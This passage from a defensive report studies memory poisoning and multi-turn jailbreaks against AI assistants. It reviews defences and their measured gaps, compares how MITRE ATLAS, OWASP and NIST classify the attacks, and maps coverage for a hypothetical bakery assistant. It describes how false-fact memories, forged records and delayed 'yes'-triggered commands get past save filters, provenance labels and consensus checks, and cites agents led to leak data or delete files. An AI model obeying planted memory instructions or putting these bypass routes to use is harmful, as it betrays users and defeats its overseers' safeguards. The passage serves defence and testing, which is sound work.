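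Torres and colleagues tested three saving policies of increasing strictness, which belong to a defence they call AM-Sentry. The middle policy illustrates how a reasonable rule can fail. A language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four points: how identifiable and trusted its origin is ($o$), how reliable it seems ($r$), how much it resembles an instruction ($t$) and how useful it would be ($u$). The program then calculates

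$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o),$$

and saves the memory if usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

Suppose an unknown sender tells the bakery's agent to copy every invoice to a new address. With $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, $V$ is 0.8, and the program rejects the memory. If the sender instead states that the flour supplier has a new bank account, the judge may score this as a plain fact, with $t = 0$, which makes $V$ zero whoever sent the email. Even with no reliability ($r = 0$), an essential fact ($u = 1$) has a usefulness of 0.6, so the program saves it. This probably helps explain why the middle policy still admitted 70–84% of the polite attacks when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

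The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This policy cut the saving rate to an average of 15% with three of the four models. The rate was still 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the format, so a small model may not be worth the savings here.

Some models filter out false memories themselves. In Hermes, the *MemPoison* attack succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-5.4 but only 12% against Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely saved the false memory. When separate software saved the memories and Claude only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet's results in the sleeper poisoning tests suggest the same pattern. A company that uses another program to save memories in order to reduce costs could lose this protection without noticing.

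Asking the user to approve each new memory, as Rehberger recommended to OpenAI, would in principle prevent many of these cases, but none of these studies measured it. Asking in the chat is risky because conditional command insertion turns a "yes" to some other question into permission to save. OpenClaw saved the entry in 68% of these attacks, compared with only 18% for explicit commands. The application should therefore display the exact entry and ask about it outside the chat, where hostile text can't supply the question. Users would still have to recognise false entries, such as a wrong bank account number.

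### Defences in storage

A provenance label records where an entry came from, so the agent can give less weight to a stranger's email than to the user's own words. Dash and colleagues recommend such labels and point out that current systems have no robust way to track provenance. They also suggest a monitor that checks saved entries against what the agent is allowed to store, do and contact, to catch unsafe entries before the agent retrieves them.

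Provenance labels work only if the attacker can't write them. FARMA gets its forged records past a simple provenance check by marking them as verified entries from the agent itself. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore built SENTINEL, a defence that also looks for structural signs of forgery, such as records that cite each other. It reduced FARMA's success rate to as low as 0%, with no false alarms on 326 genuine records, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 1%. The researchers left testing against attackers who fully know the defence for future work.

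A label that records only an entry's immediate source would also miss the influence of a planted instruction on the agent's own record of following it, since the agent did write that record. Yang and colleagues measured how often hostile text spreads to other entries. When a later session retrieved hostile text, at least some of it came from new or rewritten entries in 18–40% of cases, depending on the memory system. With attacks the researchers had refined for each system, the range rose to 37–63%. A useful label therefore has to pass from an untrusted entry to everything the agent derives from it, which could eventually mark much of the memory as suspect.

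OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, offers the open-source tool Agent Memory Guard. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes it as the reference implementation for the memory poisoning entry in one of OWASP's risk lists. The tool screens everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. Depending on the rules a company sets, it allows an entry, removes sensitive parts, quarantines it or blocks it.

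Agent Memory Guard keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry that should never change, such as a user's identity, and raises an alarm if the entry no longer matches. This would catch direct edits to the store, but not a false entry that the agent saved in the normal way, because that entry would match its own fingerprint. The other built-in detectors check for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets, unusual size and rapid changes, so they will probably work better against commands than against plausible false statements.

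A project update in the GitHub discussion *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a 94.2% detection rate on AgentThreatBench, a test set distributed with the tool. That figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, and the project's own test set may favour the attacks its detectors were built for. One commenter argues that memories that get past the scanner need a second kind of defence.

The tool's most useful feature may be its snapshots, which let a company restore the memory to an earlier state. This removes the original poisoned entry and any copies, as long as someone knows roughly when the attack happened. It also erases everything genuine the agent has learned since the snapshot.

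### Defences at retrieval

When an agent retrieves an entry, a defence can compare it with the user's request and the other retrieved memories. A check made when the entry is saved cannot have this information.

In the *MemPoison* benchmark, favouring entries from reliable sources cut the success rate of multi-entry attacks from 52% to 17%, a better result than either check before saving achieved. This is probably because such an attack fails if even one of its entries drops out. The same defence did almost nothing against a dormant entry or against a single harmful entry, which is the simplest attack in the benchmark.

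AM-Sentry's retrieval screen uses a language model to discard entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, contain instructions that don't come from a trusted source, or make outside claims that can't be verified. Without a defence, GhostWriter's planted memories changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. Combining the strictest saving policy with the retrieval screen reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. The screen made up for much of Llama's poor performance at the saving stage.

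Torres and colleagues measured how the defence affected agents' performance over a simulated working week in which deadlines and contact details changed. Under the stricter settings, agents using A-Mem chose the right tool about as often as before, and their answers' similarity to the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's performance fell more because it rejected many legitimate memories. The researchers chose the scoring weights by intuition and didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence, so the 12% figure is probably optimistic for a determined attacker.

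A-MemGuard, an earlier defence, compares the reasoning records an agent retrieves and flags any that disagree with the others. FARMA defeats it by planting enough forged records to form the majority.

### Defences before an action

The last chance to prevent harm comes after the agent has chosen an action but before it acts. The four studies that supply most of these measurements tested no defences at this stage, so the case for them is mostly theoretical. One such defence is a fixed rule about what must happen before the agent may take a certain action.

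Ordinary code can enforce such a rule without consulting the memory. In the hospital example, the import program could reject any patient data that lacks a fresh result from the checking program. The agent might still believe a forged memory that the checks were complete, but the import would fail. Karamchandani and colleagues object that an agent which always repeats its checks loses much of the efficiency that memory is meant to provide. This is a good reason to limit such rules to actions where a mistake would be serious, such as paying a new account or emailing an unfamiliar address.

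In the bakery's case, a rule like this would require the owner to confirm the supplier's new account number before any payment was made. It would not protect against a planted memory that a certain flour is the best, because the assistant only has to recommend the flour and the owner places the order.

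## How MITRE ATLAS and OWASP file these attacks

MITRE and OWASP both have an entry for poisoned memory, but neither has one for multi-turn jailbreaks. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The code that Microsoft gave to saved recommendations comes from ATLAS. OWASP, which offers Agent Memory Guard, publishes lists of the most important risks.

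### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a method of reaching that goal. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which are measures defenders can take against certain techniques, and case studies of particular attacks. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* says the catalogue is based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers.

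A case study splits an attack into steps and gives each step a tactic and a technique. In an early example from MITRE ATLAS (2026), someone obtained a program that rewrites code (resource development), used it to make many variants of one kind of ransomware (attack staging), and uploaded them to a site where security companies share samples (initial access). Several companies' products then began classifying the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run. ATLAS files this last step under persistence because the bad samples stayed in the training data.

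SpAIware, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, could be filed in the same way:

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The user has ChatGPT read a hostile web page | Initial access | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) |
| ChatGPT follows the text on the page | Execution | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| ChatGPT saves the instruction | Persistence | Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
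| An invisible image sends the user's data out | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

OpenAI's September 2024 fix for the Mac app dealt only with the last row.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, and its numbering runs to 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for September 2025. In ten months, the number of techniques grew by about half and the number of case studies roughly doubled. Much of the new material concerns AI agents. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) helped write it and move ATLAS to monthly releases, so any count goes out of date quickly.

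### AI Agent Context Poisoning

MITRE added AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning, on 30 September 2025. It was one of several techniques MITRE developed with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The entry covers attempts to persistently change an agent's replies or actions by manipulating the context its model uses. It has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread.

Memory (AML.T0080.000) covers changes that last into future chats. According to MITRE ATLAS, users control an assistant's memory through ordinary conversation, so an attacker can add to it by prompt injection, either directly or through outside content. The planted entry may be an instruction, such as to leak private conversations, or something that serves the attacker less openly, such as a recommendation for a flour brand.

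Thread (AML.T0080.001) covers hostile instructions that affect the rest of one conversation. MITRE notes that such instructions can last longer as context windows grow. If an agent works in a shared thread, such as a Slack channel, one member's message could change how the agent treats everyone else. An attacker who has stolen a user's access key can put instructions directly into any of that user's threads.

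Both belong to the persistence tactic, as do their parent entry and eight other techniques, including the poisoning of training data. Persistence traditionally means keeping access to a system after a restart or a password change. A planted memory matches this closely, since opening a new chat doesn't remove it. A poisoned thread is a weaker match because the user can usually escape it by starting a new one. MITRE says a thread may continue "over multiple sessions", where a session seems to mean one sitting, not a whole conversation.

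Crescendo, the jailbreak that escalates step by step, fits better under LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), where ATLAS names it, than under AML.T0080. It does fill a thread with text that influences later replies, and the general description of AML.T0080 is loose enough to include that. But the Thread sub-technique requires malicious instructions, and Crescendo's early messages are harmless questions. The attacker is also the user, who isn't trying to change how the assistant treats anyone else.

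The description of Memory is narrower than the attacks that researchers have since published. It refers to a single user's database, which, taken literally, excludes MINJA, where an attacker poisons a memory that many users share. It mentions only prompt injection as a way to poison memory, but in FARMA the attacker writes forged records directly to the memory store. The six classes of memory poisoning that Dash and colleagues describe would all get the same code, although some need quite different defences.

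Two related techniques can be hard to distinguish from Memory. RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) means planting text in the documents that an assistant searches for answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) A stranger who gets a false price list into the bakery's document archive has used RAG Poisoning. If the assistant then saves a sentence from the list as a fact, that step is classified as Memory. Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers changes to an agent's settings and system instructions. Some agents keep notes and instructions in similar files, so a planted line might fit either Memory or AML.T0081.

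A month after adding AML.T0080, MITRE added a mitigation for memory storage called Memory Hardening. It includes access controls, limits on the size and frequency of updates, a record of where each entry came from, and saved older versions that can be restored. MITRE points out that content filters don't replace these controls. It also suggests monitoring for repeated updates that the agent wrote itself, which might catch a planted instruction that makes the agent keep saving new copies of it.

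D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, normally links attacks to defences through artifacts, which are things that both involve, such as files or network traffic. Its entry for *AI Agent Context Poisoning* has no artifacts defined, so a defender can't find countermeasures that way.

### Why the label is still "Demonstrated"

MITRE ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label based on the evidence for its use. Under the definitions it introduced in 2025, "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

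The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS labels AI Agent Context Poisoning and both its sub-techniques "Demonstrated". Two case studies of ChatGPT support the label for the Memory sub-technique. One is Rehberger's 2024 demonstration, in which a shared Google document planted false facts. The other is ZombieAgent, an attack that Radware showed could also spread, with a compromised assistant collecting addresses from the victim's mailbox and emailing them the hostile prompt. ATLAS classes both as exercises, its term for attacks by researchers, rather than incidents.

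Microsoft's report on promotional links appeared in February 2026. MITRE added 23 case studies between January and July of that year, and none covers the links. Only four of the 23 are incidents:

- Somebody inserted code into Amazon's coding assistant that told an AI agent to delete users' files.
- A fake email tool secretly copied users' messages to its maker.
- Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities.
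- A group ran a service for getting past the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

None of these is a case of memory or thread poisoning.

One can reasonably argue for keeping the label as it is. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many recommendations were saved. The senders were also businesses promoting themselves, and MITRE may not consider them threat actors.

MITRE hasn't required success in other cases, though. It recorded the sabotage of Amazon's assistant as an incident even though a syntax error made the code fail. It did the same for malware containing a prompt injection that didn't work on any model the researchers tested. By that standard, the promotional links seem to be enough to call Memory "Realized", but they don't provide evidence for Thread.

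The label may be out of date. The Memory entry was last modified on 27 May 2026, three months after Microsoft's report, but so many other techniques have the same date that it probably reflects a general update rather than a decision about Memory. Indirect prompt injection is also still labelled only "Demonstrated", even though Khodayari and colleagues and Google both found hostile instructions on public web pages.

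MITRE ATLAS labels its LLM Jailbreak entry "Realized", but the entry covers methods ranging from role-play to altering a model's weights. A single incident involving any of these methods would justify the label, so the label doesn't establish that anyone outside research has used a multi-turn jailbreak.

The labels matter in practice because users can now filter the catalogue by them, a feature listed among MITRE's recent additions by Mike Cunningham of MITRE (2026), who is not the Cunningham who worked on Anthropic's classifiers. A security team that displayed only "Realized" techniques would see jailbreaks but not memory or thread poisoning, so this filter seems a poor way to set priorities for an assistant with saved memory.

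### What MITRE learned from OpenClaw

MITRE can add cases to ATLAS within days of an attack. On 6 February 2026 it added four about OpenClaw, the open-source agent that later appeared in several memory poisoning studies. The attacks dated from 25 January to 3 February, three to twelve days earlier. By comparison, MITRE added Rehberger's 2024 demonstration in November 2025, and added ZombieAgent more than six months after Radware published it. The OpenClaw cases seem to be an early result of the faster process that MITRE CTID calls rapid response, in which analysts investigate major AI events as they occur.

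In the case closest to memory poisoning, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. OpenClaw read the page and ran a script, which planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then send new commands to the agent, which MITRE ATLAS describes as a "command and control" agent. The planted text belongs under either Memory or Modify AI Agent Configuration, depending on whether one counts a file that feeds the system prompt as a memory or a setting.

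The other three cases depended less on what the model read. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet, some of which required no login. They gave access to passwords and keys for other services. O'Reilly also noted that an intruder could have altered users' chat history with the agent. This would poison a thread without prompt injection, a route that the Thread entry doesn't mention.

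O'Reilly then published a skill (a set of instructions that users can add to an agent) containing a hidden command. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE classes this as an exercise because O'Reilly used the access only to warn those people, although they were real users who hadn't agreed to a test. In the fourth case, a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker turn off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's computer.

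A company with the best possible filter for hostile text could still be open to at least two of these attacks, through an unprotected control page or a stolen login token.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP had an entry for poisoned memory before MITRE did. Its February 2025 guide to threats against AI agents lists Memory Poisoning first, under the code T1. The entry covers false or malicious data in short-term and long-term memory, so it makes no firm distinction between a thread and a saved memory.

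In December 2025, OWASP published a top ten for agentic applications, whose sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. An early public draft of the entry, *ASI06*, treated the context window as a kind of memory. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the published entry as the poisoning of "RAG stores, memory, or context windows" to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger risky behaviour. ASI06 therefore combines what ATLAS splits into Memory, Thread and RAG Poisoning.

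One of the leads on ASI06 explains the reasoning in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). The main concern is an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of processing it only once. The example is MemoryTrap, a vulnerability Cisco found in Claude Code, in which a routine programming task could lead to a lasting prompt injection.

Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* uses the same idea to separate ASI06 from Prompt Injection (LLM01 in OWASP's older top ten for LLM applications). Vectorize, which sells memory software for agents, says an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, while memory poisoning can take effect days or weeks later. This distinction is useful for describing effects, but many attacks belong in both categories. SpAIware, for example, was a prompt injection when ChatGPT read the web page and became memory poisoning once ChatGPT had saved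 the instruction.

A poisoned thread is harder to classify under this rule. Vectorize lists conversation history among the things an attacker can poison, but also says the agent acts on the poisoned text in future sessions. If the user closes the chat and nothing carries over, the attack looks like an ordinary prompt injection. If the application saves a summary of the chat, or other people use the same thread, ASI06 fits better. Palo Alto Networks' summary is a little broader because it includes effects across agents as well as sessions.

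Jailbreaks fit the agentic list poorly. Its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), covers attacks that change an agent's goal. A person who coaxes forbidden text out of a chatbot has manipulated its output but hasn't necessarily given it a new goal. OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications is clearer because it treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The same entry therefore covers Crescendo, a gradual jailbreak carried out by the user, and a hostile email sent by a stranger. Willison objected to merging jailbreaking and prompt injection in this way.

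### Microsoft's failure modes and NIST's terminology

Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failures in agentic systems in April 2025. It sorts the failures by whether they affect security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents or already existed in other AI systems. Memory poisoning has its own entry. In the report's test, a hostile email planted an instruction in an email assistant's memory. The attack succeeded 40% of the time at first, and more than 80% of the time after the red team told the assistant to check its memory before replying. This agrees with the later results for Hermes, which loaded its memory at the start of every session.

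The same taxonomy has an entry for multi-agent jailbreaks, in which the harmful request arises from messages between several agents, so a filter on any one agent may miss it. These differ from multi-turn jailbreaks such as Crescendo, which spread the attack over several turns with a single assistant.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its latest taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It sorts attacks on all kinds of machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. For generative AI, it separates direct prompting, where the attacker talks to the model, from indirect prompt injection. An attack's class doesn't depend on whether the model's answer depends on one message or ten.

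### Three attacks in six schemes

The table classifies a gradual, Crescendo-style jailbreak, a poisoned thread and a poisoned memory. In the last two, the hostile text comes from a web page that the user asked the assistant to read.

| Scheme | Gradual jailbreak | Poisoned thread | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Thread (AML.T0080.001) | Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
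| OWASP agent threats, February 2025 | Goal manipulation (T6), loosely | Memory Poisoning (T1) | Memory Poisoning (T1) |
| OWASP agentic top ten, December 2025 | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), loosely | ASI06 if the effect carries over | ASI06 |
| OWASP LLM top ten, 2025 edition | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Prompt Injection (LLM01), when planted |
| Microsoft failure modes, 2025 | No close match | Cross-domain prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
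| NIST, 2025 | Direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

Only ATLAS gives the three attacks three different codes. No scheme in the table has a separate entry for multi-turn jailbreaks.

ATLAS comes closest to having a category for multi-turn attacks. Its entry for LLM Jailbreak lists nine common strategies, including "Multi-turn escalation / Crescendo", and cites the original papers on Crescendo and Echo Chamber. But the listed strategies have no codes, so an analyst can't use them to label a case or search for similar ones. The entry also covers only part of the range in Li and colleagues' classification of 45 methods. It includes escalation and mentions that attackers revise their prompts until one works, but it doesn't mention exploring several branches of a conversation or splitting a harmful aim across sessions.

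MITRE ATLAS names multi-turn attacks in a mitigation called AI Red Team, added in July 2026. The mitigation recommends testing for jailbreaks with manual and automated multi-turn attacks. For poisoned threads, testers should put harmless stand-ins for hostile instructions into long or shared conversations and check whether resetting the thread removes them. For poisoned memory, they should check whether the user can see the planted entry and whether it expires.

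### Why the schemes differ

ATLAS gives people who investigate attacks a shared set of terms for recording them. This is why its entries tend to be small, each describing one step, and why MITRE wants evidence for every technique. The detail helps an analyst who needs to know whether an attacker left something behind after the first intrusion. ATLAS does not measure how likely an attack is, since even the "Realized" label requires only one real case.

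OWASP's top ten is meant to help developers and managers decide what to work on first. The list has only ten places, so it has to combine attacks that lead to similar problems. Grouping documents, saved memories and conversation history makes sense if the aim is to get a team to ask which stored text its agent trusts. The grouping is less helpful after an attack, when the team has to find out which of the three to clean.

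Research taxonomies sort attacks by how they work. Li and colleagues' categories show whether a monitor has to read one session or several linked ones, and Dash and colleagues' categories show which way of saving memories needs protection. Neither set shows how often criminals use a method. NIST's taxonomy also sorts attacks by mechanism, but its classes are much broader because it has to cover image classifiers and spam filters as well as chatbots.

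ATLAS's purpose doesn't fully explain why it has no entry for multi-turn jailbreaks. MITRE already divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms, according to how the hostile text arrives or takes effect. A sub-technique for multi-turn jailbreaks would fit this pattern and let MITRE give them their own maturity label. One could object that a jailbreak is the same behaviour however many messages it takes, and that separate codes would keep multiplying as researchers invent new variants. But the number of turns matters to a defender at least as much as the distinctions MITRE already makes, because a filter that checks one message at a time can catch many single-prompt jailbreaks and still miss Crescendo.

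## Mapping a defender's coverage and gaps

A security team can use these classifications as a checklist for its own assistant. The team lists where the assistant takes in and saves text, chooses the attack categories that apply, matches its controls and detections to each category, tests them, and records the results with their dates. Defenders of ordinary computer networks have done much the same for years with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, and have found the resulting numbers easy to misread.

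Suppose a small software firm makes the office assistant that the bakery's owner uses and also sells it to other shops. The firm has to worry about users who jailbreak the assistant and strangers who poison the memory it keeps for a user.

### Listing where text gets in

The firm's engineers find five ways for text to reach the assistant: typed messages, prompts inside links, uploaded documents, emails and web pages. They find two ways for text to enter its memory. The assistant can call a memory tool during a chat, and a separate program reads each finished conversation and stores any facts that seem useful. A similarity search then picks memories for later chats, in which the assistant can draft emails and prepare payments.

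This list rules out some attacks. The assistant never writes skills, so nobody can plant a hostile step in one. Each user has a separate memory, so MINJA, which poisons a shared one, doesn't apply. The engineers should write down these reasons, because a product update can make them invalid. For example, if the firm later lets a shop's staff share one memory, the engineers will need to consider MINJA again.

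To choose categories, the engineers can start from the ATLAS matrix or query the catalogue through its new Knowledge Graph. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the graph as an interactive way to explore the catalogue. They should leave the maturity filter off because it would hide memory poisoning. ATLAS has a single code for all jailbreaks, so the engineers divide that entry using the research classifications. They end up with eight attack types, three under LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) and five under AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080).

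### Attaching controls and testing them

The firm has five controls:

- A text filter scans documents, emails and web pages for instructions aimed at the assistant.
- A session monitor reads the whole conversation and stops replies that contain forbidden material.
- A save block turns off the memory tool in any turn in which the assistant has read outside text.
- A link rule discards any prompt that arrives inside a link.
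- Payment confirmation makes the user approve each payment to a new account.

Published mappings can suggest controls that a team has overlooked. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) mentions SAFE-AI, a companion report to ATLAS that matches ATLAS threats to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a standard catalogue of security controls for organisations. These matches show which controls are relevant to a threat, but not whether they work.

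Teams can get ready-made tests for ordinary networks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends MITRE's Caldera platform, the Center's own library of attack emulations, and Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests from the company Red Canary. Emulation means carrying out the steps of a known attack under controlled conditions, and the Center advises doing this regularly.

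The equivalents for AI are newer. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE's first emulation playbooks cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots and let the tester choose the model. In May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release the code and build plugins for Caldera.

Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, keeps a database of published attacks, labelled by the kind of attack, the part of the system it affects and the access it requires. Its entry *Persistent Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* recommends running MPBench's two-phase test on an isolated agent with a harmless planted instruction. The tester inspects the agent's memory after the first session and its behaviour in the next. A team can use the labels to place the test in its coverage map, but the entry has no severity rating to help the team decide which test to run first.

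Some attacks span several rows. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends exercises that chain ATLAS techniques, for instance from a poisoned document to a jailbreak to the misuse of a tool. It also recommends taking the surrounding steps, such as stolen passwords, from ATT&CK. The firm could send a test email, let the assistant save it, and see whether a payment goes out a week later. Separate tests might miss a failure that occurs only when one step feeds the next.

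Before it tests anything, the firm needs to decide what counts as a pass. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 attempts this is about 14%, and for 60 it is about 5%. The firm requires 60 attempts on the current model within the past three months, with no successes. The formula holds only if the attempts resemble what an attacker would send, which is harder to arrange than running enough attempts.

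A team can use ATT&CK Navigator to record which techniques it can detect and how it ranks them. A scorecard advertised in SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training company, scores data quality, visibility and detection separately. Separate scores would suit an assistant too, because a firm that doesn't log what its assistant writes to memory can't detect a false entry there, whatever detector it buys.

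A useful record for the bakery's assistant might list a delayed command in an uploaded document, AML.T0080.000 from the July 2026 release, the save block, 41 saves in 60 attempts, the test date of 12 November 2026, and the model's exact version. With these details, another engineer can repeat the test and tell when it is out of date.

### Eight attacks on one assistant

The table shows where the firm could stop each attack. "None" means the firm could act at that point but has no control there, and a dash means the point doesn't apply.

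| Attack | Incoming text | Conversation | Saving | Retrieval | Action | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation in one conversation | None | Session monitor | – | – | – | Passed in November |
| Several branches of one conversation | None | None | – | – | – | – |
| Harmful aim split among sessions | None | None | – | – | – | – |
| Document that biases the rest of a chat | Text filter | None | – | – | None | Passed in March, before a change of model |
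| Email with an instruction to save | Text filter | – | Save block | None | None | Passed in November |
| Document whose instruction waits for the user's next "yes" | Text filter | None | Save block | None | None | Failed in November |
| Email that gives a false bank account number | None | – | None | None | Payment confirmation | Never tested |
| Link that asks the assistant to remember a brand | Link rule | – | None | None | – | Passed in November |

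The delayed command got through because the assistant blocks memory saves only during the turn in which it reads outside text. When the user typed "yes" in a later turn, the memory tool was back on. Google's Gemini had the same weakness.

The firm can now count its coverage in three ways:

| What the firm counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| ATLAS entries with at least one control | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Attack types with at least one control | 6 of 8 (75%) |
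| Attack types whose control passed a recent test | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

All three figures are correct, but each could lead to a bad decision. A manager who saw only 2 of 2 might cancel next year's security budget because coverage seemed complete. The same figure would barely help a shop choose between two assistants, because any product with one jailbreak control and one memory control scores 2 of 2.

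The 6 of 8 figure would mislead the firm about what to fix first. It would lead the firm to start with branching and splitting, the two rows with no controls. Those are also the most difficult to fix, since the firm would have to link conversations and perhaps accounts. The delayed command counts as covered, although the firm's own test shows that the attack still works. Extending the save block by a few turns might take an afternoon.

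The 3 of 8 figure is the best guide to what the firm has evidence for, but it would be a poor reason to drop a control. Payment confirmation adds nothing to the figure because nobody has tested it, yet it may well be the firm's strongest protection, since it is ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The figure would also mislead a manager who tracked it each quarter, because it falls whenever the firm changes its model and recovers when the engineers rerun the tests, even if the controls work just as well throughout.

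The branching row also depends on a judgment. The session monitor treats each branch as a separate conversation, so it might catch one that escalates. The firm didn't count the monitor as coverage because it can't compare branches. A more lenient team would count it and report 7 of 8.

The retrieval column has no controls at all, which a count by rows would not show. Four of the attacks plant something in memory and need the assistant to retrieve it, so one check at retrieval could help against all four. MITRE looked for such shared steps when it investigated attacks on the OpenClaw agent. Its team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and drew the flow of each attack to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*).

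### What published benchmarks leave untested

Many developers rely on public benchmarks instead of writing their own tests, so gaps in the benchmarks can become gaps in their products. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audited six of these benchmarks. The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products.

They collected attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a grid with 24 cells. The four rows are what the attacker wants: harmful output, control of the assistant's tools, private information, or a disrupted service. The six columns are the kinds of defence that an attack gets around. An attack that wins the model over by persuasion, for example, goes in a different column from one that disguises its wording to pass a filter. They then placed the three main benchmarks in the grid by reading their documentation:

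| Benchmark | What it tests | Cells covered | Cells left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Jailbreaks | 4, two of them partly | 83% |
| InjecAgent | Indirect prompt injection | 2 | 92% |
| AgentDojo | Indirect prompt injection | 2 | 92% |
| All three together | | 6 | 75% |

The other three benchmarks added no new cells. One of them, AdvBench, supplied the requests for Crescendo's main test. None of the six benchmarks covers attacks that disrupt a service, for instance by making a model run up enormous computing costs.

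InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells in the paper's grid, although the abstract says that the three main benchmarks occupy non-overlapping cells. Only the third benchmark, HarmBench, shares no cells with the others.

Five of the 24 cells contain no attacks from the researchers' collection, so benchmarks might not be expected to cover them. Excluding those cells changes coverage little, to 5 of 19, or 26%. Oddly, one of the empty cells is information theft through indirect prompt injection, which both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test. Those attacks probably fall under another category, perhaps control of tools.

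A full grid wouldn't guarantee that multi-turn attacks had been tested, either. Neither axis shows how many turns an attack takes or whether its effects last beyond the session, so a benchmark of single prompts, such as the one from MLCommons, can fill a cell.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares its set of attacks on agents with 25 categories from two OWASP lists. The set has at least one attack in 11 categories, partially covers three, and has none in the other 11. The paper states that including a category is "a claim about presence" and doesn't mean that it tests every variant. Several of the missing categories involve things its monitor can't observe from the operating system, such as the training process or the people who read an agent's output.

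*Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes a stronger claim with less evidence. It proposes a security framework with several layers and matches each layer to the attacker goals that ATLAS lists, in what it calls a preliminary exercise. It concludes that the framework effectively addresses those goals. The same reasoning would produce the 2 of 2 figure for the bakery's assistant.

### How the choice of categories changes the count

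The firm could raise its tested coverage without changing any controls. If it split the email with an instruction to save into three rows, for invoices, passwords and contacts, and all three passed, coverage would rise from 3 of 8 to 5 of 10. Splitting the delayed command into three rows instead would lower coverage to 3 of 10.

In Iyer and colleagues' grid, coverage depends heavily on whether one counts cells or attack types. The benchmarks cover at most 25% of the cells, but those cells hold about 80% of the attack types in the collection, because researchers have written far more about jailbreaks than about anything else. Iyer and colleagues reject the higher figure because the amount of attention researchers give a threat doesn't show how important it is.

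The lower figure is no better on its own, because it weights a cell with one known attack type the same as a cell with 125.

Network defenders had the same problem with ATT&CK. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the detection rules in three commercial security products as of October 2022. Each product had rules for at least 13 of the 14 tactics, but for only 48% to 55% of the techniques. Without the rules that had low or medium risk scores, which busy analysts are less likely to act on, technique coverage fell to 25% or 26%.

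Finer categories help, as they did when the firm went from two catalogue entries to eight attack types. But nothing marks the point at which to stop dividing, and a team can also weight each type by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. If $w_i$ is likelihood multiplied by harm, and $c_i$ is 1 for a control that passed a recent test and 0 otherwise, the weighted coverage is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

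With invented scores from 1 to 3, the bakery's assistant might look like this:

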